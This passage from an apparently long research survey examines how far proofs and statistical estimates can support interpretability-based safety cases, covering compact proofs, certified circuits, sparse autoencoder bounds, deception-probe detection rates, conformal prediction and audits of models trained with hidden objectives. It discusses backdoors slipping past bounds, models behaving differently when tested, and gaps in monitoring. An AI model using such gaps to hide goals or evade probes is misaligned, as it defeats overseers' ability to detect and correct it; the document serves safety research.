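| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force: run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: also use the fact that attention rises with the size of the number | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2^21 | 34.9% |

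The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. It works because a model of this kind that gets the relevant simple inputs right must also get the more varied ones right. The number of operations grows with *v*³*k*², where *v* is the size of the vocabulary and *k* is the length of the input. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that would be about 4 × 10^17 operations, which is feasible, whereas brute force would have to check 10^100 inputs. But the formula only applies to one-layer models doing this task.

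The last two rows of the table show how easily a bound can become loose. Suppose one part of a model adds *y* to a score and another part subtracts *y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total effect is always zero, but bounding the parts separately allows a total as low as −10, because *y* can then be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this looseness by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst case, which raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

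Compact proofs could also help compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the tightness of the bound measures an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures its simplicity. Such a score wouldn't depend on a choice between zero and average ablation, because the proof covers the worst case. There is some evidence that the score tracks faithfulness. When researchers applied the same kind of proof to many models, the bound tended to be tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely.

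Even the cubic bound has a serious weakness for a safety case, because a proved accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs unaccounted for. The handful of inputs that trigger a backdoor could easily be among them.

### Why small errors add up

In these models, larger numbers get more attention. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the attention scores, so replacing the whole matrix of scores with it leaves only a small error. But the matrix is a product of four others, and multiplying them out takes time. To avoid this, the researchers approximated each of the four separately and assumed that the four errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove was trivial.

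The worst-case error can be much larger than the typical error. Suppose a model makes 100 errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. If the errors are independent, they typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model will almost certainly get it right, but a worst-case proof will fail. Depth widens this gap. If each of ten later layers could double an incoming error, a worst-case bound has to allow for an error of 0.01 growing to about 10, even if errors hardly grow in practice.

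Gross and colleagues call such errors "structureless" because they know of no pattern in the errors that would show that they cancel. They speculate that there is often no short explanation for why random errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, better interpretability wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be nothing more to understand. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst case. That might be reasonable for ordinary noise, but someone would have to justify treating the errors as random in a model that may have been trained, deliberately or not, to behave badly on rare inputs.

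### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers usually find circuits by testing candidates on sampled inputs, and a circuit's score depends on how they ablate the rest of the network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in February, search for circuits with two guarantees that hold for a continuous range of values:

- Input robustness: for every input within a small distance of the given ones, the circuit's output differs from the full network's by at most a chosen tolerance *δ*. The rest of the network stays at fixed values, such as zero.
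- Patching robustness: for each given input, the circuit's output stays within *δ* of the full network's even when the rest of the network takes any activations that an input in the chosen range could produce.

One method proves input robustness by placing a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feeding the same input to both, and using a standard verification program to bound the difference between their outputs. To find the circuit, the method starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the program can still prove the bound.

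They tested this on small image classifiers of the kind used in an annual competition for verification programs. The components were single neurons for the handwritten digits and image filters for the rest. These are the results for input robustness:

| Images | Components in the circuit (sampling / proof) | Time per circuit (sampling / proof) | Sampled circuits that were robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
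| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 50 min | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 10 min | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 17 min | 27.6% |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min | 9.5% |

All the circuits found by proof are robust by construction, whereas more than half of the sampled circuits were not robust, although they had passed the tests used to find them. The proved circuits contain only one to three more components on average, so the main drawback of the guarantee is the computing time. For patching robustness, a circuit took up to 90 minutes to compute. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average ablation were robust to patching.

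Proving that a circuit matches a network doesn't establish that the network produces its answer the way the circuit does, as one of the paper's toy examples shows. The network has two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components. It combines the components' outputs with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The result is always *x*₂. One circuit is a single component that outputs *x*₂ directly. Another consists of two different components that output *x*₁ and *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which combine to give *x*₂. Both circuits match the network on every input, and neither works if any part is removed, but they share no components.

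The same example shows that removing components one by one can stop too early. In a circuit made up of *x*₂ and two copies of *x*₁, removing any single component changes the result, but removing both copies of *x*₁ together does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. They also give conditions that ensure faithful circuits stay faithful as components are added, such as requiring both kinds of robustness and letting the patched activations vary at least as widely as the inputs.

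The method relies entirely on verification programs, which Hadad and colleagues acknowledge can't yet handle the most capable models. All their experiments are on images, and the guarantees cover only small changes to particular images.

### Passing a set of inputs through attention

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues apply a similar idea to attention heads in language models. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers let every number in every embedding vary by up to a radius *ε* and try to prove that some property of a head holds throughout that range. For example, they may prove that the head always attends most to the same token, or that a chosen group of tokens always gets at least a given share of its attention.

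The method has to keep track of how quantities depend on each other. It writes each quantity in terms of unknowns, such as *α*, that can take any value between −1 and 1:

1. A head computes an attention score by multiplying a query by a key. Suppose the query is 2 + *α* and the key is 2 − *α*. Their product is 4 − *α*², which lies between 3 and 4. If one records only that each factor lies between 1 and 3, the product could be anything from 1 to 9.
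2. To find out which token gets the most attention, the method compares scores. If two scores are 3 + *α* and 2 + *α*, their ranges overlap, but the first is always larger by 1.
3. The head converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. Suppose three tokens get between 45% and 70%, between 20% and 50%, and between 20% and 40%. Judging from the ranges alone, the second token could overtake the first. But the first and third together take at least 65%, so the second can't get more than 35%.

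These steps are exact or conservative. From the second layer on, however, the input to the attention head has already passed through a complicated calculation, which the method approximates with a linear one plus a remainder for the approximation error. The right remainder depends on the largest change in the model's gradients anywhere in the neighbourhood. This is too hard to compute tightly, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from 30 sampled points and multiply the estimate by a safety factor.

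| Model and claim | Radius | Certified | No counterexample found by attack | Time per input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters), most-attended token in layer 2 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2 (124 million), most-attended token in layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2, most-attended token in layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s in one place, about 220 s in another |
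| GPT-2 medium (355 million), most-attended token in layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 min |
| GPT-2, predicted next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% | 22 s |

The percentage of cases that a valid certificate covers can't exceed the percentage that survive an attack, so the gap between them measures how tight the certificate is. The method is nearly tight in the first layer of GPT-2, but much looser in the second layer and in the larger model.

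Except for the first-layer result, the certificates in this table count as estimated bounds here because they depend on a sampled remainder. With a safety factor of 1.5, the method certified two GPT-2 predictions that an attack then overturned. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2 and found no more such cases, but they had chosen the new factor to remove the failures on those same inputs. They argue that the certificates are still sound because a fully proved remainder is also available. On a small test model, that remainder was at least 75 times as large as the one they used, so its guarantee doesn't cover results obtained with the smaller one.

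The first layer, where no sampling should be necessary, also has a problem. At a radius of 0.005, the method certified that a token kept its share of attention in 85.4% of 480 cases in GPT-2, but under attack the token kept its share in only 44.8%. Unless the two percentages refer to different cases, about 195 certificates were false. Zhang and colleagues say of a similar excess at a smaller radius that the attack disrupts cases their method certifies, which would be impossible if the certificates were correct. The paper nevertheless reports no unsound certificates. The cause could be in the mathematics, the code or the table. A program that issues certificates needs verification, just as a simulation program does.

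Even a correct certificate with a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 would cover only one prompt that a user could type, the original. The closest two tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary are 0.030 apart, so the radius is only 3% to 7% of the smallest possible token change. Zhang and colleagues can also use larger sets, such as one containing five paraphrases of a sentence and mixtures of their embeddings, but a sixth paraphrase could lie outside that set.

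The method can still help researchers examine a published explanation. Earlier work on GPT-2's circuit for choosing the right name gave two first-layer heads the same role, attending to the earlier copy of a repeated name. At a radius of 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify the most-attended token on all 60 test prompts for one head, but on only one for the other. The second head attended to the expected token on only 36 of the unmodified prompts, so part of this difference was visible without a certificate.

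### Does "The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability" rule out useful bounds?

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove upper limits on how far an interpretable substitute can differ from the part of the model it replaces. They study sparse autoencoders and transcoders (similar tools that reproduce an MLP's output from its input).

They start with a sentence, swap words for synonyms or rephrase it, and record the activations of one token in each version. Then they draw a box around these activations, so that each coordinate ranges from its lowest to its highest recorded value. For a sparse autoencoder, they prove a statement of the form

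|*H*ᵢ − SAE(*H*)ᵢ| ≤ *δ* for every coordinate *i* and every *H* in the box.

The proof program first computes how active each feature could be anywhere in the box. It then replaces the feature's response with a straight line plus a margin of error, so it can bound thousands of features at once. A separate attack searches the box for the largest error it can find, so the smallest valid *δ* lies between that error and the proved bound. On a laptop, the proof takes about 1.4 minutes per layer for each sentence, or roughly 17 minutes for all 12 layers of GPT-2.

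The largest model on which any of these studies certified an interpretability tool is Gemma 2, with 2.6 billion parameters. In the first layer the same study tested in a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters, the median error the attack found was 0.055 when one word changed, and the median certified bound was 0.225. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the medians were 0.187 and 1.935. The certified bounds were four to ten times the error the attack found. Bounds can also be far looser. For a sparse autoencoder in the middle of GPT-2, the median bound *δ* rose from 11 to 51,200 when the box's radius rose from 0.01 to 0.5.

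The paper's discouraging results mostly concern existing tools. The errors grew in later layers, and loose proofs are not the only cause, because the errors found by the attack grew too. Under attack, 11 to 18 of the 20 most active features typically stayed in the top 20 when one word changed, and 5 to 14 did when the whole sentence changed. In one example, a request about growing a laboratory sample, the attack removed all four biology-related features from the eight most active on the word "culture". An auditor relying on those features could have missed what the request was about.

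However, the attack searches the box, and most points in it don't correspond to any sentence. In the "culture" example, Ladner and Althoff show that the features are absent at a point near the two sets of activations, but not that replacing "someone" with "somebody" removes them. It may also be correct for the features to change, because GPT-2 predicted a different next token for 21% of the one-word substitutions.

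Retraining can also reduce the errors. When a sparse autoencoder from the middle of GPT-2 was retrained with a penalty on its certified error, the bound fell by about 90% and the number of active features from 74 to 14. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

A limit on the error in each coordinate may be less useful for a safety case than it seems. Suppose a refusal score is the projection of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations onto a direction of length 1. If every coordinate can be off by 1, the score can be off by as much as √768, about 28. A smaller bound on the refusal score alone would be more useful, and the paper doesn't rule one out.

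Ladner and Althoff also state two limits of their guarantee. First, they construct the box separately at each layer, so the proofs don't yet combine into a proof about the whole model. To combine them, the boxes for the middle layer of GPT-2 would have to be about five times as large. Second, even an accurate sparse autoencoder may lack a feature for something unsafe.

Verifying a property of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Practical programs therefore sometimes fail to prove a true statement. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all networks, and developers can make a particular network easier to verify, as the retrained sparse autoencoder shows. None of these studies proves that a useful bound on an interpretability claim is impossible.

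### A proposal from physics

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because most of the detail averages out. Renormalisation is a family of methods for working out which details matter as a description becomes coarser. In each step, physicists average out the finest details and rescale what remains, so that the simpler description still predicts the same measurements. Over many steps, some influences grow and others fade. An influence that halves at each step falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps.

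Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose looking for the same structure in neural networks. Sparse autoencoders show a hint of it. A small one may have a single feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. If researchers could prove that the details they ignore have less effect at each successive level, the errors that make compact proofs fail would no longer build up.

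The paper is a research agenda whose stated aim is "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" for when researchers can ignore fine detail. It doesn't assume that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict physical sense. Distance is a natural scale in a gas, but it is unclear what the scale would be in a language model. Greenspan and colleagues suggest several candidates, including the length of the text and the strength of the patterns in the activations, and leave the choice to future work. They would also have to deal with backdoors, where a detail that is irrelevant on almost all inputs determines the model's behaviour on a few.

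### From these proofs to "this model has no hidden goal"

The claims that researchers can currently prove, or nearly prove, are these:

| Claim | Largest model | Inputs covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's accuracy is at least a given value | A one-layer transformer | All of them, on average |
| A circuit matches the network to within *δ* | Small image classifiers | Small changes to given images |
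| A head always attends most to the same token | GPT-2 in the first layer; estimates only in deeper layers | Changes too small to replace a word |
| A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer to within *δ* | Gemma 2, with 2.6 billion parameters | Boxes around the activations of sampled paraphrases |

Proving that a model has no hidden goal would require a guarantee for the whole model on every input it might receive. Covering prompts one neighbourhood at a time can't achieve this, because if each neighbourhood contains one prompt, there are as many neighbourhoods as prompts. Compact proofs avoid this problem by using an explanation of the model to cover huge numbers of inputs together, but nobody has yet explained a large language model well enough to do that.

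The proof would also need a mathematical definition of a hidden goal. All four claims in the table are about something a program can calculate, such as an accuracy or a difference between two outputs. A developer could choose a measurable substitute, such as the claim that a linear probe for deception always raises an alarm on certain inputs. That guarantee requires the activations to stay close to a known point, which the methods for passing sets of inputs through a network could, in principle, prove without relying on samples. The developer would then have a certified bound on the probe's score, but would still need other evidence that a high score means deception.

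## How far can statistical error estimates be trusted?

Developers can't yet prove bounds for most interpretability claims about large language models, so they will mainly have to rely on estimated bounds. Such a bound covers only the kinds of variation that the researchers sampled. If they drew new prompts but kept the same analysis settings, their interval shows how much the result depends on the prompts but not on the settings.

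### How many trials a detection rate needs

If a probe catches all *n* independent conversations that are known to be deceptive, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the limit as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. Supporting a detection rate of 99% requires 299 straight detections, and supporting a rate of 99.9% requires 2,995.

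Each miss quickly raises the number of trials needed. To support 99%, a developer needs 473 trials if the probe misses once and 628 if it misses twice. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies, reports a similar increase for a looser target. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

The textbook interval, the average plus or minus two standard errors, can be too narrow when a test has few cases. If a probe catches all 20 cases in a test, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. An exact two-sided 95% interval starts at 83.2%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends other methods, such as Wilson or Bayesian intervals, for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

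All these figures assume independent trials. If a probe catches a conversation about insider trading, it will probably also catch 24 copies with different names and companies, so the copies add little information. Kaur corrects for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the average number of conversations per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. With 300 conversations from 12 templates and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample is only 88. The upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 3.3%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends also reporting an interval from a model that includes the correlation directly. In either case, researchers who saw no misses can't estimate *ρ* from the hits alone, because every conversation had the same outcome. They would have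 to use the probe's numerical scores or assume a value.

Researchers also have to say what they count as a trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what users experience. Trials are even easier to miscount with a probe. If it scores every token of a 2,000-token conversation, the 2,000 scores amount to far fewer than 2,000 independent trials.

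### Circuits as estimates

A circuit is an estimate too, because researchers find it using a sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits change when researchers vary the prompts or the method.

The methods studied give every connection in the network an importance score on each prompt. The score is the change in the model's output when researchers replace the value passing through that connection with its value on an altered prompt. Researchers then average each connection's scores over the prompts and build the circuit from the highest-scoring connections. Computing the scores exactly takes a separate run for each connection, and GPT-2 has 32,491 connections, so researchers usually approximate the scores with gradients.

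In GPT-2, a connection's exact score typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its average. With the gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Using more prompts reduces the noise in the averages, but selecting connections can amplify the remaining noise. If two connections have true averages of 0.50 and 0.49, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the weaker connection will rank higher 44% of the time.

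Méloux and colleagues ran the full procedure on GPT-2 and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The tasks were choosing the right name, completing a year with a later one, and matching a verb to its noun. They varied the data by bootstrapping, generating fresh prompts, and paraphrasing existing ones. For the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so each dataset repeated some prompts and left out others. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

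| Change to the data | Average overlap between circuits | Inputs on which circuit and model disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits that each have 20 connections and an overlap of 0.561 share about 14 connections. The rows are not quite comparable, because the paraphrasing experiment left out the verb task. The average overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80 on the five combinations of model and task that all three experiments covered.

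The bootstrap changed the circuits more than fresh prompts did, which is odd because it is meant to imitate drawing fresh data. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism may be more robust than the individual connections. But the error rates also differ a lot. For the basic Llama model on the name task, the circuit disagreed with the model on 66% of inputs with the bootstrap and on 15% with fresh prompts. The experiments may therefore have differed in more than the choice of prompts.

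Changing the method mattered even more. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit with 10 connections and another produced one with 28, but the two shared only three. Their outputs differed from the model's about equally often (20% and 19%), so the rate of disagreement gives no reason to prefer either circuit. Across 330 circuits found with many different settings for the year task in GPT-2, 464 connections appeared at least once, but only a handful appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

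Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap and the relative spread of the error rate over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They also recommend justifying the settings, showing how much the circuit depends on them, and varying the strength of the intervention. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Only one of their own eight combinations meets that minimum. It is the verb task in GPT-2, where the circuit was usually a single connection.

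A method can be stable without being accurate, since one that returned the same wrong circuit every time would have perfect overlap. Unstable circuits may also still describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found 75 circuits using prompts with common or rare words, and the circuits looked different. But in all except the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search may have picked different routes through a network that has several.

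Whether this is reassuring depends on what the developer claims. Which route the circuit shows hardly matters if the claim is only that the model copies text from earlier in the prompt. But if the developer claims to have removed a dangerous capability by deleting a circuit, an alternative route could preserve that capability and make the claim false.

*CIRCUS* (2026) shows the instability by reporting how often each connection appears across a range of settings, and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead proposes a more stable method, whose circuits for image classes had an average overlap of 0.973 across random seeds.

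### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Earlier work had tested whether individual published circuits have the properties that researchers expect of them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
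- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed independence and minimality, one passed only minimality, and two, GPT-2's circuits for names and years, passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the name circuit and half from the year circuit with little loss.

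Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes unless the data show that it falls short. Almost any circuit would therefore pass with a small enough sample, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often bad circuits pass. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the full model did better on each input, so a circuit that did much better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the rest would pass. A safety case should reverse the burden of proof, so that the developer has to state a maximum tolerable difference and reject the hypothesis that the true difference is larger.

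Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones, and found the name and year circuits more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally for tests against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found apparent activity related to social emotions using the standard analysis of the time. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. To test for this, researchers can also run their method on, say, 99 randomised networks. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/100, the smallest possible with that many comparisons.

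Such a test can still be too easy to pass if researchers searched for the best circuit in the real network but not in the random ones. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by repeating the entire selection procedure on data with exchanged labels. A set of attention heads has to outperform the best sets that the same search finds in this data, where there is no real effect.

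### Errors that ordinary intervals leave out

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, shows how much an analyst's choices can matter. He varied seven choices in analyzing GPT-2's name task, such as the search method, ablation type and evaluation metric, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the part of the network responsible and how widely the computation was spread.

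Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from the early layers, and the second most common was that it came from the late layers. Differences in circuit size caused part of the disagreement, but the location still differed in 27% of pairs when Mahale compared circuits of the same size.

One of the seven choices was the random seed that selected the prompts. Fixing the seed lowered the disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the evaluation metric lowered it by 14. An interval that covered only the sampling of prompts would have missed almost all of the disagreement. Mahale studied one model and one task, and found that the circuits also differed in function, unlike the copying circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Nobody has yet established which result is more typical of large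 models.

Choosing which results to report after seeing them can also make a confidence interval meaningless. Suppose a probe's true miss rate is 1%. It will miss none of the deceptive conversations in a set of 299 about 5% of the time, which is the risk that a 95% confidence limit allows. If researchers test the probe on ten such sets and report only the one with the fewest misses, the chance that they report no misses rises to about 40%.

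A search over thousands of features creates the same problem on a larger scale. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. If none of them had anything to do with deception, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 1,640 apparent deception features. The estimated effect of the strongest one would also be too large on average, because researchers would have selected that feature for its large estimate.

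The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false discovery to 5% by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 32,768 features, the threshold becomes about 1.5 in a million, and meeting it requires more data. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that its test of whether one component affects another can't return a p-value below 2^−*B* with *B* inputs. Such a test therefore needs at least 20 inputs to detect anything at the corrected threshold, compared with five for a single test.

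A less strict approach is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false. Enkhbayar does this with "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations with one another but no connection to the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy does. With a target rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active features as related to the sentiment of film reviews, so about 13 of the 129 could be false.

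The guarantee holds on average over repeated analyses, and it depends on how well the copies imitate the real features. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, which can't reproduce how often sparse autoencoder features are exactly zero. Keeping only the most active features also excludes rare ones, and a feature for deception may well be rare.

Error estimates also omit mistakes by judge models. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts as deceptive. An interval that covers only the sampling of transcripts runs from about 8% to 12%. Human reviewers then check the judge on 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts, and it flags 90 of the deceptive ones and 5 of the honest ones. Correcting for these error rates, as with the test-awareness score for Mythos 5.2, gives an estimate of 5.9% for the true share, which is outside the original interval. The error rates are also estimates,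 and including their uncertainty widens the corrected interval to about 1% to 11%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, using cases that both humans and the judge have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that researchers should state which sources of randomness an interval covers.

### Checking predictions against interventions

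Researchers can test whether their intervals are calibrated without first listing every source of error. They record predictions before an experiment and count how often the result falls inside the stated range:

1. Fix a list of possible interventions, such as removing particular features, and choose from it at random.
2. Record a 95% interval for each effect, for example that removing a feature will lower the refusal score by between 1.5 and 2.5.
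3. Run every chosen intervention, including the ones that look unpromising, and report the share of effects inside their intervals.

Checking whether error intervals are calibrated takes a fair number of predictions. Out of 20 perfectly calibrated 95% intervals, three or more will miss about 8% of the time, so a test of that size can detect only severe overconfidence. With 200 intervals, researchers would expect ten misses, and 20 would be strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

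Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, come close to this design. They studied calculations in which a language model writes a single wrong plus or minus sign. After finding the layers that seemed responsible, they fixed their criteria for success before testing on new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they report the six failures.

They didn't attach a probability to each check, so the result doesn't measure their calibration. If they had given each check a 90% chance of passing, six or more failures would occur about 6% of the time, assuming the checks were independent. That would be a reason to suspect overconfidence but not clear proof of it.

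Their main finding shows why predictions about interventions are worth testing. They could locate the sign decision in the late layers of all five models, but subtracting the supposed sign direction reversed between 4% and 93% of the errors, depending on the model and task. The model with the best-localised decision was the hardest to change, so researchers who were confident they could steer it because they knew where it made the decision would have been wrong.

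A forecaster may also predict well without using the explanation. *Predictive Credit* (2026) tests for this by giving the same forecaster no explanation, the correct one, or one swapped in from a different experiment. If the correct explanation helps no more than the swapped one, its specific content adds nothing to the forecast. This test requires the swapped explanation to differ enough from the correct one. In two of the datasets, about three-quarters of the paired experiments had effects in the same direction, so a swapped explanation could still suggest the correct direction.

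Good calibration on such predictions wouldn't automatically extend to claims that no measurement can score, such as "this feature represents deception".

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into intervals with a guaranteed coverage rate. Suppose researchers use an explanation to predict the effects of 99 interventions and measure how far off each prediction was. The 90th smallest error is 0.8, so for the next intervention they report the predicted effect plus or minus 0.8.

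If the new case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the errors aren't normally distributed or the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation produces larger errors, which make the intervals wider.

The crucial assumption is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, show how easily it fails. They applied the method to eight small language models answering multiple-choice questions, with a target coverage of 90%. When they calibrated and tested with the same settings, the sets of answers contained the right one 90.2% of the time. When the sampling temperature or numerical precision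 differed between calibration and testing, coverage fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case, even though the questions and the models' training were unchanged.

A developer could run into the same problem by calibrating a probe on the full model and then releasing a compressed version. Doula and Mühlhäuser test one remedy, calibrating separately for each configuration and always using the widest threshold, but this protects only against the configurations included in the calibration. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) allows the mix of groups in the data to change, provided a classifier can tell the groups apart well enough. A model that behaves differently whenever it detects a test would violate exchangeability in a way that neither remedy is designed to handle.

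Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee holds only on average across cases, so intervals with 90% coverage could still miss the true value on every input that triggers a backdoor.

### A search without a sampling frame

These methods all need a defined set of cases, which statisticians call a sampling frame, and a known way of drawing from it. Anthropic's open-ended search for hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6 had neither, because there is no list of possible hidden goals to sample from at random.

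Software testers face a similar problem when they feed a program random inputs and it never crashes. *STADS* (2018) compares them to ecologists looking for new species. A tester can estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour, but can't conclude that no bugs exist. The standard estimate, from the statisticians Good and Turing, is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 1,000 sessions with an AI agent reveal 30 types of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session shows a new type is about 3%.

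Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn this idea into an upper limit that stays valid even if developers check it after every session and stop whenever they like. They tested it on real coding-agent sessions, which they had sorted into 538 types of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new type. The method can also use an imperfect judge, which in one version cut the human labels needed to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

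The method could help with failures that appear in ordinary use, but only if someone recognises them. The sessions must also be independent and come from the expected pattern of use, or from a pattern that differs from it in an exactly known way. The method puts an upper bound on the chance of seeing something new in the next session, and a backdoor with a one-in-a-billion trigger adds almost nothing to that chance.

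Kaur counts an open-ended, adaptive search as a single trial, however many probes it includes, because each probe depends on the earlier results. If that trial succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is still 95%. The search of Opus 4.6 doesn't count as even one trial, because nobody knows whether the model had a hidden goal to find.

If developers repeated the whole search on test models, each model would count as one trial. They would need 29 successes in a row to support a detection rate of even 90%, which is nearly three times as many models as Anthropic used in its exercise with planted quirks.

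## Do results on deliberately flawed models carry over to real ones?

Even 29 successes in a row on test models would only show that auditors can find flaws that other researchers planted. Auditors worry most about a goal that arises in ordinary training and that the model hides, and nobody has a confirmed example of one. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this lack of examples holds back the whole field. To measure a detector's error rates, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They lack such examples for strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

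Researchers validate their tools on deliberately flawed models. Whether the results carry over to a real model depends on how the researchers made the flaws and what resources the auditors had.

### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe its two stages of training. The Anthropic researchers first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and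 to conceal that it was doing so.

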